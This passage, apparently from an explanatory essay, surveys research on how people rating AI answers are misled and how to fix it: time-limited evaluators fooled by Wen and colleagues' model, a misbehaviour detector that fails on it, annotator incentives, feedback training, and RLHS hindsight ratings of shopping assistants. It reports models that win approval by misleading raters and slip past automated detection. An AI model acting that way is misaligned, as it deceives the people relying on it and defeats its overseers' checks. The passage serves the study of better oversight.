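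Where no automatic test exists, people with more time can often check the answers. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers to the reading questions, so ordinary careful reading was enough to find the truth. The evaluators, who had three minutes, did badly at the same task. An expert might be faster, although Wen and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that a developer who spot-checks a few answers can be misled in the same way as the evaluators. An automated detector did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

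Paying for good results helped in the maze experiment, but in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well annotators corrected an AI system's suggestions. Recruiting people who distrust AI has a drawback. Annotators with negative attitudes to AI corrected its suggestions more often, but they also changed more suggestions that had been right.

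Telling people when they are wrong may do more. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts an AI model had written. Those who received no feedback did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below the 50% expected by chance. Those told after each answer whether they were right felt no more confident on average, but their confidence became justified. Spotting machine-written text is a different skill from spotting a false statute, but people can evidently unlearn this kind of overconfidence.

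A developer can also collect the rating later, once the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. One was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customers learned something about what they had bought. Then 200 people on Prolific each tried one of the assistants. They rated it from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had chosen met their requirements, and rated the assistant again.

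| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally. Once they knew it, they easily saw the difference, without needing expertise or a bonus. The purchases were imaginary and the training feedback came from a language model, so the method still needs to be tested with real customers and real ratings. It also works better for problems like a faulty television than for advice whose effects take decades to appear. But many questions people ask chatbots have answers that become clear within months. In the deposit example, a developer could ask the tenants who took the model's advice whether they got their money back.
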